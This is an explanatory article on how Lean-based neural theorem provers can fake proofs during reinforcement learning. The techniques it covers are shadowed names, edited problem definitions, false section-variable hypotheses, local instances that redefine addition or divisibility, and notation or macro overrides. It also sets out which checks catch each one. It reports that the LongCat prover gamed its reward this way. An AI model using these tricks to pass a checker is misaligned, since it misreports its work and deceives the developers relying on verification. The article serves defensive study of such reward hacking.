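# How neural theorem provers can fake Lean proofs with notation, macros and options, and which checks catch them

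## How Lean checks a file and how a prover's file earns reward

Neural theorem provers are language models trained to write mathematical proofs in a formal language, where a program called a proof assistant can check every step. Most recent provers use Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cloud service for checking Lean files, lists AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover, Seed-Prover and Aristotle among the systems built on Lean 4. Most of the files these provers write import Mathlib, a community library with over 250,000 formal theorems.

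Developers also use the checker in training. They give the prover a theorem (the target theorem), compile the file it writes, and reward the prover if Lean reports success. But Lean's report applies only to the file as written. If the prover is allowed to write text around the target theorem, its file can pass without proving the theorem as its author meant it.

### From text to a checked theorem

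Three declarations adapted from Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the language's reference manual, make up a complete file:

```lean
def addThree (k : Nat) : Nat := 1 + k + 2
theorem excludedMiddle (Q : Prop) : Q ∨ ¬ Q := Classical.em Q
theorem simpleEquality (Q : Prop) : (Q ∨ False) = Q := or_false Q
```

The first line defines a function on the natural numbers (`Nat`). The other two lines are theorems, each with its statement before the `:=` and its proof after. `excludedMiddle` states that for every proposition Q, either Q or its negation holds. `simpleEquality` states that "Q or False" is the same proposition as Q. Both proofs just cite a library result.

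Lean takes each command (one top-level declaration) through every stage before starting the next, as Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains for version 4.27.0. First, the parser turns the command's text into a syntax tree, which records, for example, that `1 + k + 2` is a sum whose left part is also a sum. A successful parse means that the text fits the grammar in force at that point, but doesn't determine what `+` means.

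The elaborator is the part of Lean that turns source text into fully explicit terms. It expands macros (rules that rewrite one piece of syntax into another) and fills in whatever the author left out. Lean uses `+` for many types, and declarations called instances define how an operation works on each type. For `1 + k + 2`, the elaborator searches the available instances and finds the library's addition on `Nat`. In the second line, it replaces `∨` and `¬` with the library's `Or` and `Not`. The elaborator turns a theorem into two explicit terms, one for the statement and one for the proof. Because the elaborator is large and users can extend it, Lean's design does not rely on it being free of bugs.

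The kernel then checks whether the explicit proof proves the explicit statement. In Lean's type theory, a proposition is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so this is type checking, which a small program can do. Longer proofs usually consist of tactics, commands that build the proof step by step. The kernel checks the terms that tactics produce, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness (Lean manual, version 4.34.0-rc2).

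Once the kernel accepts a declaration, Lean adds it to the environment, its record of every declaration accepted so far. Later lines can then use that declaration. When the file ends, Lean saves the additions to a compiled `.olean` file, which other files can import.

According to Lean's manual page on validating proofs, written for version 4.31.0, a clean build means that the elaborator has interpreted the statement using the syntax and instances of the current file and its imports, and that the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms found there. The guarantee therefore depends on what the file and its imports contain. The kernel receives only the term that the elaborator puts in place of a symbol such as `∨`, not the symbol that a human reader sees. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, also says that users trust the parser and the elaborator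 as well as the kernel unless someone exports the proof to a separate checker. The manual page distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the malicious.

### A statement depends on the lines above it

A Lean file consists of a header, which lists the imports, followed by a sequence of commands. Each command can change the state in which Lean handles the next one. According to Lean's *Source Files and Modules* (version 4.30.0), a command may add syntax that the parser uses from then on.

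The meaning of a statement therefore depends on what is in effect when Lean reaches it. The imports determine which definitions exist. Open namespaces determine what a short name refers to. For example, after the command `open Classical`, the bare name `em` also refers to `Classical.em`. Importing a file does not open its namespaces. The notation in force determines how symbols parse, and the instances determine which operation a sign like `+` stands for. Some options also change how the elaborator treats text, such as whether an unknown name in a statement is an error or a new variable.

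Text after a theorem can't change what the theorem states, unless it contains code that tampers with the environment itself. Once the kernel has accepted `excludedMiddle`, the environment holds an explicit term built from `Or` and `Not`. A new notation for `∨` on line four would change how Lean parses line five, but not the theorem on line two.

This makes the text before the target theorem the sensitive part of a prover's file. If the prover is allowed to write or change that text, it is called the editable context. The trusted statement is the target theorem as its author wrote it, compiled without any text from the prover.

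### `sorry` and the axioms

Lean lets people work on unfinished proofs by writing `sorry` in place of any missing proof. It accepts the theorem but warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. The elaborator inserts an axiom called `sorryAx`, which supplies a term of any type, so Lean accepts it as a proof of any statement. The warning appears only for the declaration that contains the `sorry`, so a theorem that cites an unfinished lemma from an imported file compiles without a warning.

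An axiom is a constant that Lean takes as given, with no proof. Anyone can declare one, and Lean has no way to test whether it is consistent with the rest. The manual's own example takes two lines:

```lean
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The kernel has no objection to this, because 2 = 5 really does follow from a false assumption.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` applies to quotients, the types that result from treating related elements as one. It makes the images of a and b in the quotient equal if the relation holds between a and b. `Classical.choice` takes the fact that a type has at least one element and returns an element. Mathematicians use it all the time, although Lean's textbook calls it "entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation",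 since the fact alone gives no way to compute an element.

The command `#print axioms theoremName` lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other results. In the three-line file above, `addThree` depends on no axioms, `simpleEquality` depends only on `propext`, and `excludedMiddle` depends on all three of Lean's standard axioms. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the proof of the theorem or of a result it uses is unfinished. Native evaluation, in which a proof relies on the result of running compiled code, can add other entries. Since version 4.29.0, the tactics that use it introduce a separate axiom for each computation.

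### Reward from a proof checker

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it produce many attempts and making the high-scoring ones more likely. A proof assistant can score these attempts without human labour. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop. The model receives a formal statement and writes 32 candidate proofs, and Lean compiles each one in full. A proof that passes earns a fixed positive reward, and one with an error or a timeout earns a penalty. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) writes the same outcome signal as 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise.

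Both teams use a training method (GRPO, group relative policy optimisation) that scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same theorem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If 16 of the 32 proofs pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one passes, it gets about +5.6 and each failure gets about −0.18. By design, then, the method most strongly reinforces rare successes at hard theorems. The formula doesn't take into account how a file passed, so a fake proof that is the only one of the 32 to pass also gets about +5.6.

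Finer feedback does not stop fake proofs from earning reward. Kim and Yun add a score for each tactic so that the model learns where a failed proof went wrong, but every tactic in a file that passes gets the full score of 1, and that would include the tactics of a fake proof.

A server compiles the proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a common choice, Kimina Lean Server, which accepts a complete Lean proof as text and returns a success status, any error messages and a report on `sorry`. The `sorry` report has to be separate because `sorry` produces only a warning, and Zhang and colleagues ignore warnings as long as the proof passes, since a harmless redundant step triggers one too. Speed matters because a single training step can involve thousands of candidates, according to Xin and colleagues, who timed 5,000 proofs on one machine. Starting Lean afresh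 for each proof took a median of 5.14 seconds, against 0.75 seconds for Kimina Lean Server, which keeps Mathlib loaded between requests.

Training pipelines differ in how much of the file the model writes. In the most restrictive ones, the prover returns only a proof body, which the pipeline pastes after the target theorem's statement. In others, the prover returns a whole file, including anything above the target theorem.

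There is good reason to let a prover write above the theorem, because mathematicians break hard proofs into lemmas, and in Lean a lemma must come before the theorem that cites it. In a small example from Xin and colleagues, a language model's first attempt to prove a claim about the greatest common divisor of two odd numbers failed to compile. Their tools extracted two intermediate steps from the attempt and placed them above the main claim as lemmas. The model then proved one, an automatic repair tool proved the other with a single tactic, and the reassembled file passed.

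*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a Meituan prover that gamed its reward during training, makes this format part of the task. Each file contains a list of helper lemmas, then the target theorem, then its proof. On PutnamBench, a set of formalised problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, the model solved 28.9% of problems when it worked through lemmas and 10.4% when it wrote the proof in one piece, with 32 attempts and feedback from Lean in both cases. On the easier MiniF2F benchmark, the figures were 93.9% and 90.2%. The search procedure also differed between the two modes, so the lemmas may not account for the whole gain, but a developer would still be reluctant to give it up. An `open` line above the theorem is a smaller convenience that lets the prover use short names for library results.

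### Checks between the file and the reward

Developers have six kinds of check to choose from, and they can combine them.

- A compile check accepts a file that produces no error and no warning of an unfinished proof.
- A text match tests whether the wording of the target theorem appears unchanged in the submitted file.
- A syntax-tree check parses the file and rejects forbidden or altered components without running it.
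- An axiom audit lists the axioms that a theorem depends on and rejects any that the developers do not permit.
- Kernel replay sends the compiled declarations through the kernel again in a fresh process.
- A statement comparison tests whether the compiled target theorem, with every definition it uses, equals the trusted statement.

An axiom audit identifies the axioms that proofs depend on, but it does not recheck the proofs as a kernel replay does. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), a Lean verification of programs for the Ethereum blockchain, therefore used both. Its audit started from all 102,116 constants in the library, followed every dependency, and found only the three standard axioms. The audit used a purpose-built script because `#print axioms` can miss axioms that a theorem reaches through certain imported types, an issue still open when the paper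 came out.

### Two ways to cheat

A file can pass without proving the target theorem if the kernel checks a different statement or never checks the theorem at all. The only other ways are through added axioms, which an audit can list by name, and bugs in the kernel.

Both came up in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, a discussion among Lean developers and users that Limperg (2023) started. Eric Wieser observed there that one line hidden in a long file, `instance : Add Nat where add _ _ := 5`, would let him prove 2 + 2 = 5. The line makes every sum of natural numbers equal to 5. The kernel would be right to accept the proof, since the statement is true under that definition of addition, but a reader would assume the statement was about ordinary addition.

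Limperg's example bypassed the kernel and didn't change the statement being proved. He defined a command that added a theorem named `falso` directly to the environment, with the statement `False` and a nonsense proof. Lean treats everything in the environment as already checked by the kernel, so an ordinary proof could cite `falso` and pass. When Kevin Buzzard ran `#print axioms` on such a proof, Lean reported that it depended on no axioms. A cruder way to avoid the kernel is to stop Lean before it reaches the target theorem, so that it never checks a proof and reports no error.

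## Shadowed names, other namespaces and added variables

A prover can change a statement's meaning by shadowing one of its names, which means defining a new object so that the name refers to it instead of the library's object.

### How Lean resolves a name

Every declaration has a full name. Inside a block that begins with `namespace hack`, `def sqrt` creates an object with the full name `hack.sqrt`. Declarations outside any namespace block belong to the root namespace, which an author can refer to explicitly by writing `_root_.` before a name. Mathlib's square root for real numbers has the full name `Real.sqrt`.

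When the elaborator reaches a short name, it considers the candidates in a fixed order. In simplified form, the Lean Language Reference's *Identifiers* gives this order:

1. variables bound within the statement or proof itself, such as the `x` in `∀ x`;
2. section variables, which a `variable` command declares for everything below it;
3. names in the current namespace, then names in the namespaces around it;
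4. names from namespaces that an `open` command has opened.

In an example from the Lean Language Reference's *Namespaces and Sections*, a file defines `color` as "yellow" at the root and as "green" inside the namespace `Forest`. Within `Forest`, `color` refers to the "green" definition, and Lean gives no warning.

When several candidates have equal standing, the elaborator tries them all and accepts the name only if exactly one works. If two opened namespaces both contain a string called `x`, Lean reports an ambiguity. If one `x` is a string and the other a number, and the context requires a string, Lean uses the string.

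In practice, root names and opened names have equal priority, even though the root could be seen as the outermost surrounding namespace, which would give its names priority. In *Opening namespace causes ambiguity*, Fischer (2024) opened his own namespace, which contained a theorem called `or_assoc`. Lean listed his version and the library's root version as possible interpretations and used neither.

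A prover gains nothing by opening a namespace that holds a fake object while the library's object is still available under the same short name. The library's object must fit wherever the target theorem uses it, or the trusted statement would not compile. If the fake fits there too, Lean reports an ambiguity error. To shadow the library's object, the prover has to leave out the `open` line that made it available, or put the theorem inside the namespace that holds the fake.

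The prover also can't replace the library's object directly, because Lean keeps one declaration per full name. A file that imports Mathlib and defines `Real.sqrt` again fails to compile. For the same reason, Xin and colleagues' tool for merging Lean files has to rename one of any two declarations that share a name but differ in type. A fake therefore needs an unused full name, which a new namespace always provides.

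A fake definition can sometimes go in the root namespace, if its name isn't already taken there. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* sorts the fake proofs from its training into nine patterns, and its example of one pattern defines a function `pow` at the root that always returns 0. Its description of the pattern also mentions `Set` and `Nonempty`, but those names already exist at the root once a file imports Mathlib, so a fake version of either would have to go in another namespace. The fake `pow` affects only statements that contain the word `pow`. It doesn't change the `2025 ^ n` in the original problem, because Lean interprets `^` through notation and instances.

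### A square root that returns its input

Xin and colleagues give a complete example of shadowing through a namespace:

```lean
namespace hack
def sqrt (r : ℝ) := r
end hack
section
open hack
theorem impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := by rfl
end
```

The second line defines a function that returns its input unchanged. The command `open hack` then lets the rest of the section refer to it as `sqrt`. No `open Real` line competes with it, so `hack.sqrt` is the only candidate, and the elaborator uses it. With the numerals left in short form, the source text and the explicit terms compare like this:

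```lean
sqrt 4 = 4                -- source text
@Eq ℝ (Real.sqrt 4) 4     -- trusted statement
@Eq ℝ (hack.sqrt 4) 4     -- submitted statement
```

`@Eq ℝ a b` is the explicit form of `a = b` for real numbers. The trusted statement is false because the square root of 4 is 2, but the submitted statement is true because `hack.sqrt 4` unfolds to 4. The tactic `rfl` can prove the submitted statement because it proves an equation if both sides become the same term once Lean unfolds the definitions.

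The trick adds a definition and an `open` line above the theorem in the source file. It leaves the theorem's own line unchanged, so a text match passes. However, the compiled type contains `hack.sqrt` where the trusted statement has `Real.sqrt`, and Xin and colleagues' verifier rejects the file because of that mismatch. Checking the axiom list doesn't catch the trick, because the file uses only the standard axioms. The other tricks in this section don't need extra axioms either.

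A person who prints the theorem may still miss the fake. When Lean displays a term, it looks for a shortened name that still refers unambiguously to the right object, according to the documentation of its name-resolution code. Inside the section where `hack` is open, `sqrt` is such a name, so Lean can print the statement as `sqrt 4 = 4`. After the section ends, Lean prints `hack.sqrt` instead. The option `pp.fullNames` makes Lean print full names everywhere.

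### Changing a definition supplied with the problem

Many problems include their own definitions. A prover that returns the whole file can edit one of these definitions without changing the theorem's text or introducing a new name.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* illustrates this with problem B3 from the 2025 Putnam competition. The problem concerns a nonempty set S of positive integers. Whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025^n − 15^n is in S as well. The theorem states that S must then contain all positive integers. Suppose that the problem file first defines `year` as 2025 and that the theorem uses `year ^ n - 15 ^ n`. The fake file changes the definition to:

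```lean
def year : ℕ := 15
```

The difference is now 15^n − 15^n = 0, which every positive integer divides. The competition problem can therefore be proved in a few lines. S is nonempty, so it contains some n, and the condition for that n alone puts every positive integer in S.

This change is harder to find in the compiled theorem than the fake square root. The trusted and submitted statements both contain the constant `year`, with the same full name and type. Lean stores the value, 2025 or 15, with the definition and not in the statement, so a check that compares only the two compiled types misses the change. It has to compare the definitions too. A text match that covers only the theorem also misses the change, because the altered line is elsewhere in the file.

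The prover can also change a definition that the theorem uses only indirectly. If the problem defined `year` from a second constant, the prover could alter that constant and leave `year` untouched. *Adversarial inputs*, a chapter of the kernel guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, warns that an adversary may redefine deep dependencies because no referee will examine them. It also mentions names spelled with lookalike Unicode characters, which make the printed output appear normal. A minimal type checker protects against neither, because the declarations are logically sound and only the human reader is misled. A comparison tool therefore has to follow every definition down to the trusted library.

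### The target's name in another namespace

Two Lean declarations can share a short name if their full names differ. In one of Xin and colleagues' examples, a theorem called `main` sits inside `namespace Paper`, so its full name is `Paper.main`. The same file could contain another theorem called `main` in the root namespace, with a different statement.

This matters for any pipeline that looks for its target by short name. Suppose the target is `Paper.main` and the prover adds a trivial theorem `main` at the root. A script that searches the text for "theorem main" may find the trivial one. If the script adds `#print axioms main` at the end of the file, after `Paper` has closed, Lean resolves `main` to the trivial theorem and lists its axioms, so the report would not show any forbidden axiom that `Paper.main` depends on.

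Using the full name fixes this example, but not every version of it. An unclosed namespace lasts until the end of the file, so if the prover's text ends inside `namespace decoy`, any command the pipeline appends also runs inside `decoy`. There, `main` means `decoy.main` if it exists, and even `Paper.main` means `decoy.Paper.main` if the prover has defined it. Writing `_root_.Paper.main` removes the ambiguity.

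The same rule applies when the pipeline pastes the target theorem below the prover's lemmas. If the prover leaves `namespace hack` open, the pasted theorem lands inside it. `sqrt` then refers to `hack.sqrt` even if the header contains `open Real`, because the current namespace takes precedence over opened ones. The theorem's text is unchanged, so a text match passes, but its full name is now `hack.impossible`, so looking up `impossible` in the root namespace finds nothing.

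A prover that writes the theorem line itself can avoid that failure. In Lean, putting `_root_.` before the name in a declaration keeps the current namespace from being added to it. Inside `namespace hack`, a theorem declared as `_root_.impossible` would have the expected full name, but its statement would still use the fake `sqrt`. A strict text match would detect the added prefix, and the compiled type would still contain `hack.sqrt`.

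A proof file may also lack the target theorem altogether. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, pointed out that lean4checker, a kernel replay tool, doesn't check that the expected theorem exists. Mario Carneiro added in the same discussion that a compiled file can be well formed but empty. Rute proposed looking up the declaration by name in both the candidate and a reference file, and requiring the same type. This would also catch the crudest pattern in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, where the fake file declares a theorem with the target's exact name but the statement `True ↔ True`.

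### Hypotheses added with `variable`

Lean's `variable` command declares variables once for use in the declarations below it. It can also declare a hypothesis, including an impossible one such as `variable (h : False)`. If Lean adds `h` to the target theorem, the theorem becomes "if False, then the original claim", which can be proved whether or not the claim is true, because anything follows from False.

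*LongCat-Flash-Prover* lists contradictory premises of this kind among its patterns. Whether the bare `variable` line is enough depends on the version of Lean. Lean used to add a variable to a theorem if either the statement or the proof mentioned it, so a proof that used `h` brought `h` into the statement. The developers ended this in version 4.11.0. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.11.0* (2024), the change ensures that nobody can alter a theorem's statement by editing its proof. Since then, Lean has added a section variable to a theorem only in these cases:

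- the theorem's statement mentions it;
- an `include` command names it and no later `omit` command removes it;
- another variable that Lean has already added mentions it;
- it is an instance argument (one that Lean fills in by searching the available instances) and refers only to variables that Lean has already added.

The manual for Lean 4.22.0 has the same rule, which can also break honest proofs. In *Variables not imported*, De Frutos Fernández (2024) describes declaring `n` and the hypothesis `hn : 1 < n` as variables and using `hn` to prove `0 < n`. After an update, Lean no longer recognised `hn` in the proof, because the statement mentions only `n`. Another user recommended adding `include hn`.

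The prover can write that line too. The LongCat team compiled its files with Lean 4.15, so adding a false hypothesis there would have required `include h` or one of the other routes. The rule for instance arguments seems to offer one. Mathlib's `Fact` class turns any proposition into something that instance search can supply. The line `variable [Fact False]` refers to no other variable, so, taken literally, the rule adds it to every theorem below without an `include`. Lean 4.11.0 also introduced the option `deprecated.oldSectionVars`, which restores the old behaviour.

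The new rule covers theorems but not definitions. Gy (2025), in *Variable inclusion defs vs. theorems*, wrote the same proof as a `theorem` and as a `def`, using a section variable only in the proof. Lean rejected the theorem and accepted the definition. So if a pipeline accepts a `def` in place of the target theorem, a proof can add a false hypothesis from a section variable without using `include`.

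Section variables can also shadow constants, since Lean considers them before any global name. A prover could leave `def year : ℕ := 2025` in place, declare a variable also called `year`, and include the hypothesis `year = 15`. The theorem would then be about the variable, but a check that the supplied definition is unchanged would still pass.

All these versions leave the theorem's wording unchanged and make the change in the lines above it. The compiled type shows the change, because each added variable or hypothesis becomes an extra argument of the theorem. Lean warns about some included variables that a proof doesn't use, but a fake proof uses its false hypothesis, so it doesn't trigger this warning. An axiom audit would list a declared `axiom cheat : False`, but it doesn't list the hypothesis `h`, because `h` is part of the theorem's statement.

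### Unknown names that become variables

In Mathlib, the symbol π stands for the constant `Real.pi` only after `open Real` or a similar command. If the prover deletes that line, π is undefined, and Lean would normally report an error. But when Lean 4's `autoImplicit` option is on, an unknown name in a theorem's statement becomes a new variable, and Lean infers its type from the context. A stricter setting limits this to short names, which still include single Greek letters such as π. Mathlib turns `autoImplicit` off for its own files, but that setting does not carry over to other files that import Mathlib, and a prover can turn the option on with one `set_option` line.

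Turning π into a variable does not always make a theorem easier to prove. If π becomes an arbitrary real number, a proof of the new statement would also prove the original as a special case. For example, sin π = 0 would become the false claim that the sine of every real number is 0.

This is dangerous when Lean infers a different type for π. For example, a theorem might falsely claim that some rational number q equals π. In the trusted statement, Lean converts q to a real number and compares it with `Real.pi`. Without the `open` line, Lean can infer the type of π only from q, so it should make π a rational variable. The theorem then states that for every rational number π there is a rational number q equal to it, and choosing q = π proves it.

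A reviewer reading the submitted source could easily miss the change, because the main sign is a missing line and the theorem's wording, including π, is the same. In the compiled type, `Real.pi` is gone and the theorem has an extra argument named π.

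## Notation and local instances that change what symbols mean

A fake function called `pow` doesn't change the meaning of `2025 ^ n`, because Lean interprets `^` through notation and instances. But a prover that can write above the target theorem can change those too.

### From `1 + 0` to an explicit term

Lean interprets `1 + 0` in two steps. First, a library rule expands `+` into the function `HAdd.hAdd`, where the H stands for "heterogeneous" because the two inputs and the result may have different types. Then Lean finds an instance that supplies the addition operation and passes it to `HAdd.hAdd` as a hidden argument.

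The second step is to find that instance. *Lecture 1*, from a 2026 course on Lean, compares this to a lookup in a database of known classes. Its example is a function that adds two values of an arbitrary type α. Lean rejects the function without the assumption `[Add α]`, which means that α has an addition operation. For natural numbers, Lean looks for an instance of `HAdd Nat Nat`. A general library rule, `instHAdd`, reduces this to finding an instance of `Add Nat`, and the search normally ends at `instAddNat`, whose operation is `Nat.add`.

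If several instances fit, Lean tries those with a higher priority first. Among instances of equal priority, it starts with the most recent and stops at the first one that works. Instances are therefore easier to fake than names, because Lean reports an ambiguity error when a name has two equally good readings but lets a second instance of `Add Nat` replace the first without any message.

Lean also doesn't check whether the new operation behaves like addition. The class `Add` only requires a function that takes two elements of a type and returns an element of the same type, so Wieser could define a sum that always equals 5.

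### Addition that multiplies

In May 2025, Rute gave a two-line example:

```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line declares an instance of `Add Nat` whose operation is multiplication. When Lean reaches the theorem, it finds this instance before the library's. The left side then unfolds to 1 × 0, which is 0, so `rfl` can prove the equation. With the numerals left in short form, the terms compare like this:

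```lean
1 + 0 = 0
-- trusted statement:
@Eq Nat (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) 1 0) 0
-- submitted statement:
@Eq Nat (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instNatAdd) 1 0) 0
```

Rute reports that the file passes `lake build` (Lean's build command), lean4checker and `#print axioms foo`. He adds that this is not a kernel bug, and all three tools do give correct results. The build succeeds because the elaborator found a meaning for every symbol and the kernel accepted a valid proof. lean4checker runs the same valid terms through the kernel again. The axiom list contains nothing suspicious because multiplying 1 by 0 requires no added assumption. None of these tools has the trusted statement to compare with. One condition the Lean 4.29.0 manual gives for relying on lean4checker is trust that nobody has used Lean's extensibility to change how the statement is interpreted.

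Printing the theorem doesn't reveal the local instance by default. According to Rute, both `#check foo` and `#print foo` show `1 + 0 = 0`. Lean displays `HAdd.hAdd` as `+` and hides the instance, which is the only part that differs between the two explicit terms. The fake square root prints as `hack.sqrt` once its section has closed, but `foo` looks the same everywhere. The option `pp.fullNames` makes no difference, because it only lengthens names that Lean already prints. The option `pp.all` reveals the instance, but the reader still has to notice that `instNatAdd` is not `instAddNat`.

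Because the instance is `local`, it stops applying at the end of the file. Someone who imports the file therefore sees a theorem that reads `1 + 0 = 0`, even though `1 + 0` evaluates to 1 in their own file.

Replacing an instance can also make a theorem harder to prove, because much of Lean's automation assumes the library's version. In *Instance override phenomenon*, Jäckle (2025) made `+` on natural numbers mean subtraction. Evaluating `2 + 3` then returned 0, since subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. But the simplification tactic `dsimp` apparently still reduced `2 + 3` with ordinary addition, and the theorem failed with an error that Jäckle found bizarre. Wieser replied that this was arguably a bug. Mathlib's lemmas about addition also contain the library's instance, so they generally don't apply to a sum built on a fake one. The trick therefore works best when the altered statement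 has a short proof that needs no lemmas about the altered symbol.

### Divisibility that always holds

Putnam problem B3 again provides the example in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. The fake file adds one line above the theorem:

```lean
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

The symbol `∣`, which means "divides", gets its meaning from the class `Dvd`. The new instance returns `True` for any two natural numbers, so `a ∣ b` now holds for every `a` and `b`.

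In this problem, S must contain every positive divisor of 2025^n − 15^n for each n in S. Since 2025 = 135 × 15, the difference equals 15^n × (135^n − 1). An honest proof has to show that, for each positive integer d, some n in S makes d a divisor of that number, which takes real number theory. The fake proof avoids this work:

1. Take any positive integer d.
2. Since S is nonempty, pick some n₀ in S.
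3. The claim that d divides 2025^n₀ − 15^n₀ now unfolds to `True`, so the one-word proof `trivial` establishes it.
4. By the condition on S, d is in S.

The remaining lines only confirm that S contains nothing except positive integers, which the problem assumes.

The fake instance, unlike the edited definition of `year`, appears in the compiled type in place of the library's instance, so just comparing types can catch it.

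An always-true relation helps here because divisibility is the condition for membership in S. In a theorem that assumes `a ∣ b`, it would make the proof harder, since the assumption would give no information. A relation that never holds would help there, because the assumption would be false and the theorem would follow by contradiction.

The LongCat team describes this pattern as providing a fake instance for types with no elements, such as `False`, but its example works differently. Lean would accept an instance claiming that `False` has an element only if the instance supplied one. An instance of `Dvd ℕ` needs only a relation between natural numbers, and a relation that always holds qualifies.

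### Notation and term macros

A prover can also interfere with the first step, when Lean expands notation. The `notation` command defines a pattern of symbols that stands for a term, and `infix`, `infixl` and `infixr` are shorthand for defining operators written between two arguments. A term macro also turns syntax into a term, but uses a more general rewriting rule. Macros can rewrite commands and tactics too, but a term macro is enough to change a statement.

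Mac (2022), in *Trouble with a `rw`*, used such a rule in an honest experiment. Mac had defined a function `add` on natural numbers that recurses on both arguments, and then wrote:

```lean
infixl:65 (priority := high) " + " => add
```

The number 65 sets how tightly the operator binds, and the `l` makes `a + b + c` mean `(a + b) + c`. Below this line, `0 + 0` means `add 0 0`, and Lean doesn't search for an instance of addition.

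The priority matters because the library's rule for `+` still applies. When two rules match the same text, Lean's parser chooses the longer match, then the one with the higher priority. If the rules are still tied, the parser keeps both readings, and Lean reports an ambiguity error if both type-check, as it would for an equally ranked fake name. Setting the fake rule's priority to `high` breaks the tie, so Lean uses the fake `+`.

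A prover can avoid the tie in two other ways. It can leave out an `open` line. Without `open Real`, for example, it could define π as the number 3, and no other notation for π would be active. It can also use `macro_rules` to add a new expansion rule to syntax that the library already defines. The text then has only one parse, and Lean tries the newest expansion rule first.

Two modifiers, `local` and `scoped`, limit where a notation or an instance applies:

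- With no modifier, it applies from its declaration to the end of the file, and in every file that imports that file.
- With `local`, it applies until the end of the section, namespace or file that contains it.
- With `scoped`, it applies inside its namespace and wherever an author opens that namespace.

Declaring a fake rule `local` therefore keeps it out of the rest of a project, but it can still affect a target theorem that Lean elaborates while the rule is in force.

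The notation commands can also disguise terms when Lean prints them. For simple patterns, `notation` and `infix` also create a reverse rule for printing, so `add 0 0` appears as `0 + 0`. If the notation is local, Lean prints `add` once the scope ends. A term macro doesn't create a reverse rule automatically, but a user can write one by hand for any function. For example, such a rule can make `hack.sqrt` print as an ordinary square root in every file that imports the rule.

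### Does the printed statement read back as the proved one?

Pollack (1997) asked how someone could come to believe Fermat's Last Theorem when given only computer files that supposedly contain a formal proof. He distinguished whether the files contain a correct derivation from whether the derived formula means what its author claims. A kernel settles the first question. For the second, people usually read the statement the system prints.

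In 2012 Freek Wiedijk named a property of proof assistants, Pollack-consistency, after Pollack. In Kubota's summary, a system has this property if it can correctly parse the formulas it printed itself, so copying a printed theorem back into the system should give the same statement. Wiedijk examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other proof assistants.

Rute's theorem fails this test in a fresh file. If a reader imports his file, types `1 + 0 = 0` as a new theorem and offers `foo` as the proof, Lean will reject it, because `+` is ordinary addition there and the new statement is false. The same attempt succeeds in the original file, below the local instance. There, the printed text reads back as exactly the statement that Lean proved, but it still misleads a human reader. The round trip is therefore good evidence only if the second reading takes place in a file that the prover could not influence.

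This weakness is older than Lean 4 and doesn't require an adversary. *Stateless HOL* (2011) describes a version of HOL Light that lets users remove a definition safely. If a user then defines the same name differently, the printed form of an older theorem can parse as a different statement. The kernel is sound, and the fault is in the printing and parsing code. The paper suggests a simple fix: the printer should check that each constant is still the current one with its name, and raise an error if it isn't. Lean already makes a similar check when it shortens names, but not when it hides instances.

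Printing everything would solve the problem, but the result would be hard to read. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) studies how much a printer can safely leave out. Its example is a pair of constants, c and d, that share one unspecified type. If Isabelle prints the pair as (c, d) and then reads it back, type inference gives each constant its own type, so the new term is more general than the original. The paper therefore looks for just enough type annotations to recover the original term. Lean has the added difficulty that users can change its grammar. *Adversarial inputs* calls protection against misleading statements an open issue, partly because Lean's users rely heavily on custom syntax and macros.

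### Honest uses

Ordinary Lean files contain the same kinds of declaration. Chambert-Loir (2024) built the natural numbers from scratch for a course, defined addition on them, and declared an `Add` instance so that students could write `n + m`. Because his instance is for a new type, it doesn't override anything in the library. A rule that allowed instances only on types defined in the same file would accept his code but reject Mac's, which declares an `Add Nat` instance as well as the new notation. Such declarations can interfere with each other even in honest work. A theorem in Mac's file failed until Mac removed that instance.

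Some uses of `local` affect how Lean finds proofs but can't change a theorem's statement. In an example from Lean's textbook, the line `attribute [local simp] Nat.add_assoc Nat.add_comm Nat.add_left_comm` lets the simplifier use three laws of addition for the rest of the section. A filter that rejected every file containing the word `local` would reject this harmless one too.

Problem statements themselves depend on scoped notation. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* includes a solution to a 1990 Putnam problem whose answer is n! + 2^n. The file opens the namespace `Nat`, which makes `!` mean factorial. A developer who banned all notation commands and `open` lines from the editable context would have to supply the ones each problem needs, and the prover would lose abbreviations it might want for its own lemmas.

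Harmless instances can also cause false alarms in stricter checks. Rute worries that a prover's extra lemmas and definitions might cause instance search to find an instance that is equivalent to the one in the trusted statement but not identical. The compiled types would then differ even though the theorem's meaning had not changed.

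## Macros and custom elaborators that change what commands do

A Lean file can change how Lean handles syntax, including the word `theorem`, the tactic `simp` and the command `#print axioms`. A prover can use altered notation to change what the symbols in a statement mean, and altered commands to change what Lean does with the whole theorem or what it later reports about it.

The parser labels each command or tactic in the syntax tree with a kind, and Lean then looks up the handlers for that kind. It tries macros before elaborators and newer handlers before older ones, moving on if a handler signals that it doesn't support the syntax. The same order applies to built-in handlers, so a file can define its own handlers that run before them.

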